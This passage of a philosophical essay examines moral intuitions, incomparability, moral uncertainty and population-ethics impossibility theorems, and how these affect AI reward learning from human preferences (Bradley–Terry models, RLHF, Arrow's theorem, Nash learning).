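Peter Singer makes a similar argument about trolleys. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like pushing the man than when they considered cases like diverting the trolley. Singer suggested in 2005 that we evolved to recoil from killing at close range because people could kill that way a million years ago, whereas nobody could kill by diverting a trolley until the last century or two. He doesn't think it matters morally how long a method of killing has existed. Greene likewise argues that judgments based on duties and rights are less justified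 than judgments based on consequences.

Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain scans contribute almost nothing to this argument. They may show that our reaction depends on whether the killing is up close and personal. To conclude that the reaction is unreliable, we also have to assume that this feature doesn't matter morally. We can't learn that from a scan, so we have to rely on a moral intuition, as the people who refuse to push do. This also makes Daniels's demand for independent support hard to meet, because the background theory now depends on a judgment very close to the one in dispute.

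Berker also argued that the emotional reaction does not match the verdicts it is supposed to explain. In a case from Frances Kamm, the five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will then crush a bystander. This is about as close and personal as the footbridge case, yet many people think you may push the turntable.

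Michael Huemer used debunking in 2008 to defend the Repugnant Conclusion. He thought people reject it partly because they can't grasp how large the population of lives barely worth living is. A billion and a trillion feel much alike, so we fail to notice how much value those lives add up to. He also suspected that we picture ourselves living in each world and choose the more pleasant one, and that we imagine a life barely worth living as worse than it is.

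The study of donations to save birds supports the point about numbers. If we undervalue large populations, that would explain why we accept Quality, the condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion, but not why we accept Inequality Aversion, which says that small benefits to enough people can outweigh large losses to a few. So Huemer gives us a reason to drop Quality in particular.

But many people also think that 2,000 people at welfare level 80 would be worse than 1,000 people at 100. People can easily grasp the number 2,000, and a life at 80 is very good. Huemer's argument about large numbers therefore doesn't cover this case, though he could still say that people are picturing themselves in each world.

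Debunking may also discredit judgments we want to keep. Natural selection explains why we think pain is bad, since animals that minded pain avoided injury. If this explanation discredits the judgment, it also discredits most of utilitarianism. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that evolution would not have favoured caring equally about everyone, so debunking doesn't discredit the principle of universal benevolence. Their reply may protect the claim that everyone's good matters equally, but it doesn't protect any particular view of what is good for people.

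Joyce and Sharon Street have used debunking arguments against all our moral values. Dale and Saad think such global arguments are probably the least plausible kind, because when an argument would overturn much of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. Debunking is therefore of limited use, and works best when we can show that people make the same mistake about things other than morality, as they do with large numbers.

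Singer took the evolutionary explanation as a reason to abandon reflective equilibrium, since the method starts from judgments he thinks we should ignore. The method's defenders answer that his explanation is a background theory, so anyone who accepts it can use the method to revise her judgments. Singer considers a method that can accommodate every criticism "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts the charge, but points out that the method does forbid us to exclude any class of considered judgments before we start.

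### What would you want if you knew more?

People have limited time to reflect, and they make mistakes, so ideal-preference theories ask what a person would want if she could reflect under much better conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm introduce the idea with the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. Perhaps the desires that matter are the ones she would have if she knew more and could choose which to keep, rather than the ones she happens to have.

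In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a powerful AI a goal of this kind, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but he would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. The full proposal also improves people's characters and their shared history, which makes the result much harder to predict.

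Muehlhauser and Helm thought that reflection might remove the contradictions in a person's preferences, because people who notice that their preferences conflict sometimes change them. They also hoped that reflection would make different people's values more alike. If two people worship different gods and both learn that neither god exists, they lose one reason to want different things. Finally, they suggested that the brain has several systems for assigning value, and that the one that handles deliberate planning may already be fairly consistent. On this view, habits and impulses hide a set of preferences that could be written as an objective function.

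Better information would certainly fix some conflicts. But the conflicts in the population theorems don't depend on any missing fact that an ideal judge could discover. Arrhenius and Temkin have spent years on their paradoxes, and neither has found a claim he is willing to give up. A much cleverer version of either man might see which claim to reject, or might just see the conflict more clearly.

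A commenter on the forum thread *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* points out that a person's judgments might also settle in different places depending on the order in which she hears the arguments, or might never settle at all. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations show how the order could make a difference. Muehlhauser and Helm list as an open problem whether a person's values can be extrapolated to a unique result, and they think the condition about growing up together is especially vulnerable. People who grew up together in a monastery would presumably want different things from people who grew up together in a casino.

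David Sobel raised a more basic problem in 1994. To judge which life would be best for you, your ideal self would need to know what it is like to live each one. But some experiences can't be combined. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish may be not knowing about the alternatives, and your ideal self knows about all of them. She could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would have to remember them all at the end, and we don't know how that would affect her judgment.

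Sobel also doubted that we should defer to such a judge. The judge would be so much better informed than you that she might see your life as you would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that you would be better off dead. Peter Railton's version of the theory relies on what your ideal self would want for you as you actually are, rather than for herself. This avoids some silly results. For example, an ideal self who knows the way doesn't want a map for herself, but she would want you to have one. Railton's version doesn't answer Sobel's objection, because the ideal self's wish that you were dead is also a wish about you as you actually are.

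Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to diverge, so he wanted the AI to act on people's wishes only where they cohere. Suppose we extrapolated Ana's judgments along a hundred different routes. All of them might lead to the view that she must save the drowning child, but they might split evenly on whether she may keep the five dollars. The AI would then act on the judgment about the child and leave the question about the money open.

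## Does leaving some comparisons open avoid the conflict?

Ana may never work out by reflection whether she can keep the five dollars, and perhaps nobody should insist on an answer. Many philosophers think some pairs of options have no ranking, or no definite one. A theory that leaves such pairs open gives a partial ordering, which might fit intuitions that no complete ordering can.

### A lawyer, a philosopher and $1,000

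Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, imagines a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The legal career improves slightly, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the original careers were equally good, it would have to be, because u(law) = u(philosophy) and u(law + $1,000) > u(law) imply u(law + $1,000) > u(philosophy). So it seems that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good either. This is the small-improvement argument, and there are three common explanations of what it shows:

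- Ignorance: one career is better, or they are exactly equal, but we can't tell which.
- Vagueness: "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and this is one of them.
- No ranking: neither career is at least as good as the other, and no further fact or definition would change that.

Chang thinks ignorance can't explain every case. Suppose you have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You know how both drinks taste to you, so there seems to be nothing left to find out. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of one drink may fade before you taste the other. Chang suggests comparing two dresses instead, since you can see them side by side. Her reply works best for matters of taste, because people can be mistaken about careers, and even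 more about right and wrong, however carefully they compare the options.

If there is no ranking, the careers may be incomparable. Chang thinks they are on a par, which is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a long line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone hopeless, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small difference can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with every sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. This argument resembles the paradox of the heap, and many readers will doubt it for that reason.

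Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that all such cases are borderline cases. He takes Sartre's student and varies the danger of his journey to Britain. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is easy, and staying is definitely better if it is nearly hopeless. Somewhere in between, neither is definitely better. Broome describes this zone with "sharpenings", ways of making a vague word precise. Each sharpening of "better" puts the boundary between leaving and staying at a particular level of danger, and a claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

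He used to support this view with his collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries, and nothing else about a country's size matters to him. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must definitely be large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France must definitely not be large.

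Broome accepts that this refutes the principle, though he considers the example contrived. He now relies more on the idea that the case for leaving gets steadily stronger as the journey gets safer. Vagueness explains this, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. If there were a zone with no ranking, it would be less clear what was getting stronger inside it. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out real gaps in the ranking.

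### At least two gaps

Whatever explains the gaps, Eckersley wants them in machines that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build machines that reject one particular condition while people disagree so much about which to reject. He proposes either partial objectives, which leave some pairs of options unranked, or uncertain objectives, which give each pair a probability that one option is better.

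How many pairs would a partial ordering have to leave open? Take the short proof about populations, and suppose that A is a population of excellent lives that Quality protects. The conditions then make four requirements:

- Mixed is at least as good as A (Dominance Addition).
- Twos is at least as good as Mixed (Inequality Aversion).
- Threes is better than Twos (Egalitarian Dominance).
- A is at least as good as Threes (Quality).

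Suppose we leave only A and Threes unranked and meet the other three requirements. Threes is then better than Twos, which is at least as good as Mixed, which is at least as good as A. By transitivity, Threes is better than A, so we have ranked them after all. The same happens for any pair and any length of cycle, because the remaining requirements always form a chain between the two options. So we must leave at least two of the required rankings open.

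Leaving two comparisons open can be enough to avoid the conflict. Eckersley's example is a theory of Broome's that resembles critical-level utilitarianism with a vague critical level, say somewhere between 0 and 10. At every level in that range, Threes is better than Twos, and Twos and Mixed are equally good. But Mixed is better than A only if the level is below about 1.01, and Threes is better than A only if it is below about 2.02. The theory therefore leaves exactly two requirements open, Dominance Addition and Quality.

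### One chance in four

For uncertain objectives, Eckersley proves a lower bound on the probability of violations. Suppose we are sure that some complete and transitive ordering is correct but not sure which. Every such ordering breaks at least one requirement in the cycle, so an ordering with probability p adds at least p to the sum of the requirements' failure probabilities. The orderings' probabilities total 1, so that sum is at least 1. In a cycle of n requirements, at least one must therefore fail with probability 1/n or more.

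Four equally likely orderings reach this limit exactly:

| Ordering, best to worst | Probability | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Threes, Twos, Mixed, A | 25% | Quality |
| A, Threes, Twos, Mixed | 25% | Dominance Addition |
| Mixed, A, Threes, Twos | 25% | Inequality Aversion |
| Twos, Mixed, A, Threes | 25% | Egalitarian Dominance |

Each requirement has a 75 percent chance of holding. Someone certain of Egalitarian Dominance has to drop the last ordering, which leaves at least one of the other requirements with a chance of failing of one third or more.

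Longer cycles allow more confidence in each step. The series from torture to headaches has 25 steps and a comparison between its two ends, so each of the 26 requirements could be about 96 percent likely to hold.

### Is an unranked pair a condition half met?

When a theory leaves a required ranking open, Eckersley counts the condition as "uncertainly satisfied". Arrhenius would count it as violated, which is why his 2011 theorem also covers incomplete orderings. A theory that rejects Quality meets the other three requirements in full, whereas one that leaves open the rankings required by two conditions fully meets only the other two.

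We could weaken the conditions to require only that one population be "not worse than" another. The cautious version of Dominance Addition already does this, but weakening any one condition alone still leaves a contradiction. Weakening every condition except Egalitarian Dominance removes the conflict, but the theory may lose most of its content. An ordering that ranked populations only when Egalitarian Dominance required it would satisfy all the conditions, but it would leave open whether adding a million people in torment to A makes things worse.

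Even this way of avoiding the conflict fails if the gaps come from ignorance or vagueness. Someone who merely doesn't know the correct ordering still knows that it breaks a condition. On Broome's view, each sharpening of "better" is a complete ordering, so each one breaks a condition. It is then definitely true that some condition is false, though there may be no particular condition that is definitely false. This is easier to accept than having to name the false condition, but the intuitions behind the conditions still can't all be true.

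### Parfit and imprecision

Parfit hoped that imprecise comparisons would let us avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and Arrhenius describes how this proposal developed in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. Parfit asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. The two are comparable, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, but it seems absurd that they could be precisely equal. Parfit called them imprecisely equally great. This relation isn't transitive. Einstein and Mozart may be imprecisely equal, and so may Mozart and the physicist Niels Bohr, even if Einstein was greater than Bohr.

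Parfit first thought that populations of different sizes are only imprecisely comparable. Arrhenius tried to persuade him that imprecision is more likely to come from conflicts between values, and Parfit changed his published lecture accordingly. He had in mind a conflict between how much welfare people have and the quality of the best things in their lives, such as art, science and deep love. Suppose we start with a population of people with excellent lives and move gradually to a vast population with lives barely worth living. At each step, quality falls slightly and the number of people rises. Parfit could say that each population is imprecisely as good as the one before, but that the last is worse than the first.

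The version of the argument with added people is harder to reject. In one step, the best-off fall from 101 to 99 and the others rise from 95 to 99. Parfit had to deny that this is an improvement and say that the two populations are only imprecisely equal. He admitted that this seems implausible but found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe. Arrhenius replies that it is difficult to see any conflict of values here, since the best things in life could improve more for the people who gain than they worsen for the people who lose.

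Arrhenius also points out that a life can contain the best things and still be barely worth living, such as one with sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. We could move from excellent lives to these mixed lives by adding suffering, without taking away any art or love, so there is no loss of quality to block the steps. If lives of muzak and potatoes contain slightly more welfare than the mixed lives, then by Egalitarian Dominance a population with the muzak lives is better than an equally large one with the mixed lives. So if we can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion for mixed lives, we can't avoid it for muzak and potatoes either. Parfit mentioned these mixed lives but set them aside. He might have said that weighing splendid years against horrible ones is itself a conflict of values.

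Leaving comparisons open wouldn't help when the number of people who gain can grow. Even if one person's slight loss is only imprecisely comparable with another person's equal gain, the change should become an improvement once enough people gain. The imprecision blocks the argument only if it lasts however many people gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Chang admits that parity rarely lasts like this, because a large enough raise does make one career better than another. She suggests that the steps towards the Repugnant Conclusion may be an exception.

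### Swapping jobs until you are worse off

Someone who hasn't ranked some options against each other may still have to choose between them. Eckersley suggests that a machine in this position could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to decide between them. Each of these responses has problems. For example, doing nothing is also a choice, and the person asked may not be able to rank the options either.

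Amartya Sen suggested that we may choose any option as long as no available option is better. This rule can go wrong when applied to one choice at a time. Suppose Lena thinks that more pay makes a job better, but that a difference of a few thousand dollars never settles whether law is better than philosophy. She starts as a philosopher earning $60,000.

| Offer | Her ranking | What she does |
|---|---|---|
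| Leave philosophy at $60,000 for law at $100,000 | Unranked | Accepts |
| Leave law at $100,000 for philosophy at $55,000 | Unranked | Accepts |
| Pay $1,000 to return to philosophy at $60,000 | Better | Accepts |

After two permitted swaps, Lena has a job she ranks below her first one. After the third, she has her first job back and is $1,000 poorer. Her ranking contains no cycle, unlike Ana's in the money pump.

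The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh answers that careers reward commitment, so the reasons for having either career are also reasons not to switch constantly. Broome thinks Lena may change her mind, provided she disowns her earlier choice instead of endorsing both. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, committing to one can create a new reason to stick with it. These answers work well for a person with a career, but less well for an official who approves a series of small grants and has no reason to feel committed to any of them.

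A simple safeguard is never to accept an option that is worse than one you have already given up. Lena would then refuse the second swap, but a colleague with the same ranking who had never held the $60,000 job could accept it. No objective function that scores only jobs fits both of them, so the function would also have to score their histories. If Lena instead decided to always choose law when her ranking didn't compare two jobs, a function of jobs alone would work, but only because she had settled the comparisons she had left open.

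Goodman's *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) concludes from parity that an objective function can't always represent human decisions, and that AI should not resolve some choices. He is right about a single function. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that giving each option a range of values instead of a single number doesn't capture parity either. But we could use a set of functions, and call one option better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. This wouldn't distinguish parity from incomparability, but it would represent which comparisons are left open, and a machine could use it.

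A set of functions also helps with a puzzle about risk from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A coin toss will decide Lena's career, and she can choose between two tickets:

- The first gives her philosophy plus $1,000 on heads, and law plus $1,000 on tails.
- The second gives her law on heads, and philosophy on tails.

Each ticket gives her an even chance of either career, and the first always adds $1,000, so it looks better. Yet however the coin lands, the job she gets from the first ticket is not better than the one she would have got from the second. Hare thinks she should take the first, but philosophers still disagree. If she averages each ticket's two outcomes using each function in her set, the first ticket always scores higher, because every function assigns value to the extra $1,000 in both careers. Broome could make the same argument using sharpenings.

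### Acting when you don't know which theory is right

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true could treat the theories as possible states of the world and maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, they would multiply how strongly each theory supports it by their confidence in that theory, then add up the results. Suppose Ana is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent confident in a view like Ross's, on which promises matter in themselves.

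| | Utilitarianism (60%) | Ross's view (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Ben | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Food bank | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

She should help Ben. But utilitarianism and Ross's view don't share a unit. If we multiply utilitarianism's scores by ten, which changes nothing within the theory, the food bank wins by 6 to 2. The same problem arises when we compare two people's welfare.

We could give both theories the same range by scoring each one's best available option 1 and its worst 0. The food bank then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a third option, in which Ana stays in bed. Utilitarianism ranks this far below the others, at −9, and Ross's view ranks it level with the food bank. After rescaling, helping Ben scores 0.9 under utilitarianism and wins overall by 0.94 to 0.6. Adding an option that neither theory recommends has reversed the verdict. This violates Brown's dominance condition,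 so no single function of Ana's acts fits both choices. Fixing the range once for all possible options would avoid this, but total utilitarianism has no best possible population to score 1.

With a fixed scale, expected choiceworthiness is an objective function, so the impossibility theorems apply to it too. If each population gets 3, 2, 1 or 0 points for its place in each of the four orderings, all four populations average 1.5. Threes is then no better than Twos, which violates Egalitarian Dominance. Theories that produce large totals can also outweigh the others. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in average utilitarianism and 1 percent confident in total utilitarianism, and counts one unit of average welfare the same as one unit of total welfare. A scores 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,099. A population of 110,000 people at welfare level 1 scores about 1,101, so 1 percent confidence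 in total utilitarianism is enough to bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley notes that less direct ways of weighting total welfare have the same result if the weight has no upper limit.

A moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, replaces the averaging with debate, bargaining and voting. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. Ana's 60 utilitarian delegates care little about Saturday, so they might let her help Ben if the other 40 support a large donation to charity. To make this deal, each side needs to know only how much the two issues matter on its own theory, so nobody has to compare the theories' units. But how much each side can demand depends partly on the rules for what happens if talks fail, and Eckersley thinks parliaments still have a version of the exchange-rate problem.

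A parliament may not behave like an objective function. If each of the four orderings gets 25 delegates, and they vote on two populations at a time, they prefer Mixed to A, Twos to Mixed, Threes to Twos and A to Threes, each by 75 votes to 25. If the chair starts with A against Threes, then puts the winner against Mixed and that winner against Twos, the parliament chooses Twos, although everyone in Threes is better off. Ana could instead ask the delegates for a complete and transitive ranking and write it as an objective function, but the ranking would break at least one of the four requirements.

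## Does learning the objective from people avoid the conflict?

Perhaps nobody has to write an objective function down. People are much better at recognising a good answer than at defining one, so a computer could infer the function from their choices. Chatbot developers already do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer, to these choices and train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers.

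Eckersley replies that the impossibility theorems apply to every complete and transitive ordering, however people arrive at it. A learned score is such an ordering, so it must break at least one condition in each theorem. The people who train the system share these conflicting intuitions, so their answers to a long series of comparisons will conflict too. He adds that learning from people who exist now may favour person-affecting views, since people who might exist later can't take part.

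### What happens to conflicting answers

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If s(a) and s(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + e^(s(b) − s(a))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. If a's score is 1 point higher than b's, the probability is 73 percent, and if it is 3 points higher, 95 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

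Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her sister's husband, who is having an affair. It could advise her to tell her sister (A), to confront the husband first (B) or to stay out of it (C). Three judges rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, so their two-to-one majorities form the same cycle as the three friends' did over restaurants. A probability of two thirds requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so a perfect fit would need

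s(A) − s(B) = s(B) − s(C) = s(C) − s(A) = 0.69.

But the three gaps must add up to 0, because each score is added once and subtracted once. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with the same numbers to show that some preferences don't fit any set of scores.

The best fit gives all three answers the same score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if each option can have its own score, the best-fitting scores rank options by their average win rate. Here each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so its average win rate is one half. Three judges who didn't care and tossed a coin each time would produce the same scores on average, so the scores don't distinguish conflict from indifference.

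Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so in the ideal case training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that depends on that answer's score. If the scores are equal, the probabilities don't change. A chatbot that told 70 percent of people to stay out of it before training will still do so afterwards, even though two of the three judges think confronting the husband is better.

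The same thing can happen with a single supervisor who accepts all four conditions in the short proof about populations. Suppose she picks Mixed over A, Twos over Mixed, Threes over Twos and A over Threes. If the system asks each question equally often, all four populations get the same score, which violates Egalitarian Dominance. If it asks the first three questions nine times as often as the last, the scores rise by about 2.1 at each step from A to Mixed to Twos to Threes, which violates Quality instead. So the choice of questions can determine which condition the function violates, even if nobody intends this.

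A reward model that can't distinguish between some answers may hide a cycle. Dong and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the descriptions of the options became more detailed, the model lost less information, but there were more conflicts that no score could fit. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. More detail can therefore expose a conflict, although it removed one in Horton's case of the two children.

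### One judge or three?

You can't tell from pooled answers whether people disagree with each other or with themselves. The two-to-one results about the affair could come from three judges with consistent rankings, or from one judge who changes her ranking with her mood. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data the model receives. This includes who answered, what goal they had in mind and any passing mistake, all of which the Bradley–Terry model treats alike.

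We could tell them apart by asking each person many questions and keeping each person's answers separate, as Guzmán and colleagues did with their war scenarios. If each judge is consistent, we can fit a function to each one, and the only remaining problem is how to combine the functions. But if one judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time, the function fitted to her answers gives A, B and C equal scores, and information about other people won't help.

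Ana's cycle arose because she noticed a different consideration in each comparison. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), such uneven attention generally produces choices that no Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly. A steady bias is harder to detect. If a rater always leans towards short answers, scores can fit her choices perfectly, and the function will reward brevity. Scores could also fit a framing effect that pushed everyone's answers the same way. A good fit is therefore evidence that the answers are consistent, but not that they are considered judgments.

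Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 percent of users gain 1 from leaving it out and the other 20 percent gain 10 from including it. Including it produces an average gain of 2, compared with 0.8 for leaving it out, but it loses four comparisons out of five and gets the lower score.

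### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to AI trained on human feedback and concluded that no such AI can respect every user's private preferences. His example of Sen's theorem doesn't work. Two raters consider three statements: that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. The first rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting individual rights requires ranking "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". But the second rater's ranking meets both requirements. It also respects the raters' only shared preference, "complicated" above "fascist", so there is no inconsistency.

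Sen's theorem still holds for other rankings, such as those of the prude and his neighbour. A chatbot can avoid many such conflicts by giving different users different answers, and Mishra recommends building models for particular groups.

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters rank a fixed list of options. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that raters see only a small sample of the possible answers, and that a reward model must also score answers nobody has seen. One person's repeated answers may show how strong her preferences are, which Arrow's theorem leaves out, since she will probably change her mind more often when two options seem close to her. But once we pool many people's answers, a close result may mean only that people disagree, not that their preferences are weak.

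Arrow's conclusion still applies to the Bradley–Terry model despite these differences, because the model's scores break one of his conditions, that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. It then adds a second shade of blue, which everyone ranks just below the first.

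| Comparisons won | Red | Blue | Green | Second blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours | 7 | 6 | 2 | |
| Four colours | 9 | 11 | 4 | 6 |

With three colours, red gets the highest score, although three out of five people prefer blue. Adding a fourth colour gives blue the highest score, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Near-copies like the second shade are common in practice, as Halpern and colleagues note, because a chatbot can word the same advice in many ways.

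Many developers replace the raters' answers with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores. This ranks options by how many majority contests they win, so blue comes first with or without the second shade. It doesn't help with the affair, because each answer still wins one contest and loses one.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that some set of scores matches every majority preference if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. It also shows that, when at least three people rank the answers and their rankings vary at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. This is less serious than it sounds, because one cycle among thousands of answers is enough, and the answers in it may be nearly the same.

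### Is universal moral alignment impossible?

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, make the broadest claim of this kind, that no single system can satisfy the moral views of every cultural group. They present no data, and their proof needs little mathematics. Each group calls every action acceptable or unacceptable in a given situation. A system achieves "universal moral alignment" if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. They make three assumptions:

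- Each group's judgments are internally consistent.
- In some situation, one group accepts an action that another group rejects.
- The system can't avoid the problem by refusing to act, and anything it does must be acceptable to at least one group.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions. Suppose a chatbot plans the menu for a school party. Some parents accept pork and others don't, but all accept lentil soup, so the chatbot can satisfy everyone by choosing soup. When Habib and colleagues state their result, they describe the groups' views as "irreconcilably disjoint", which rules out shared options like the soup. The conclusion does follow from that stronger assumption, but it then amounts to little more than the claim that nobody can satisfy groups who accept nothing in common.

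A second result concerns systems that satisfy no group. Suppose that each of three groups gives its own favourite action a value of 1 and the other groups' favourites 0.1, and requires an average of at least 0.5. A system that picks one of the three favourites at random gives each group (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, so it satisfies none of them. But a system doesn't have to choose at random. Habib and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem here, but that theorem is about whether voters gain by misreporting their preferences and doesn't imply an even split. A system that always took the first group's favourite action would satisfy that group, and the total value across the groups would be the same.

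The paper assumes that each group is consistent, so its results concern only disagreement between groups. Each group's judgments in effect form an objective function that scores acceptable actions 1 and the rest 0. If everyone belonged to the same group, the argument would give no reason to doubt that a single function could represent their morality.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

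*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models make more consistent choices, even though they are trained on the writing of millions of people who disagree. The study collected models' preferences between pairs of outcomes and fitted a Thurstonian model to them. This resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but each outcome's utility varies randomly along a bell curve, and the outcome with the higher utility on that occasion is chosen. Larger language models were more decisive, their preferences contained fewer cycles, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

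The accuracy test counted only which outcome a model favoured, not how strongly, so it is weaker evidence about the distances between utilities, which matter when outcomes depend on chance. Decisiveness is also doubtful evidence of a complete ordering, since the model may only be following a fixed rule, as Lena would be if she always chose law. And a model's answers about its preferences in an experiment may not match its choices when it is doing a task.

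Eckersley's objection applies even to a model whose choices fit a utility function exactly. Anyone using the model's choices between populations as a guide to ethics would still need a reason to think that the condition those choices violate is the right one to give up.

### Instead of a single score

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes an alternative that extends the Bradley–Terry model by separating the part of people's choices that scores can explain from the part that forms cycles. The judges' answers about the affair would then look different from coin tosses, though the model wouldn't determine which advice the chatbot should give.

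Nash learning, which Google DeepMind introduced, does choose. It estimates how often people prefer one answer to another, then trains two copies of a model against each other, rewarding each copy for giving answers that people would prefer to the other's. With the five people and their colours, the best strategy is always to say blue. With the three judges, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, because always giving the same answer would lose to one of the others. Liu and colleagues see this variety as a way to preserve minority opinions. It seems less attractive for moral advice, since whether the sister finds out about the affair would depend on chance.

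Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on whether they refused harmful requests. The method detected where the two goals conflicted. When the researchers made it cautious, so that a wide range counted against an answer, it was much less likely to prefer answers that complied with harmful requests. Caution works well here because refusing is usually safe. It would be less useful to a doctor with one donor kidney and two patients who both need it, because every option is bad for someone.

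*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values, and a single number can't represent values that people are unable to weigh against each other. One alternative it proposes is to keep several objectives separate, for instance by scoring each option once for honesty and once for kindness. When the scores conflict, the options stay unranked, and the system needs another rule for choosing, with all the difficulties Lena had with her jobs. Habib and colleagues would also change the questions, so that raters could call both answers acceptable, or neither, instead of always having to pick one.

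Tan and colleagues mainly propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. This makes many conflicts irrelevant, because an assistant that books trains doesn't need to rank populations. But norms within a role can also conflict, as when a defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and also be candid with the court. The negotiators would have to settle such cases in advance or leave them to judgment. They might also reach a compromise where no ranking of outcomes would provide one, since people can accept the same rule for different reasons.

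Developers can also write down a list of principles to guide the comparisons between answers, as Anthropic did in 2022 with Constitutional AI. If they then fit a single score to those comparisons, the earlier problems arise again, with principles in place of judges. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the score can even reverse a unanimous verdict, ranking an answer above one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

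Their example of the problem has only one judge, who gives honesty a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.2.

| Answer | Warmth | Honesty | Her value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Second | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we limit the learned weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1, the best fit gives warmth a weight of almost 1 and honesty about 0.06. The learned score then ranks the third answer above the second, although the judge is perfectly consistent and prefers the second. This happens because two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in warmth, and predicting those confidently improves the fit more than getting the small third comparison right. With several principles, their disagreements can limit the weights similarly. Hollender and Kraiczy find that some more flexible functions can also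 fail, but that a simple weighted sum respects unanimity under ideal conditions, including comparisons that are equally large and spread evenly in all directions.

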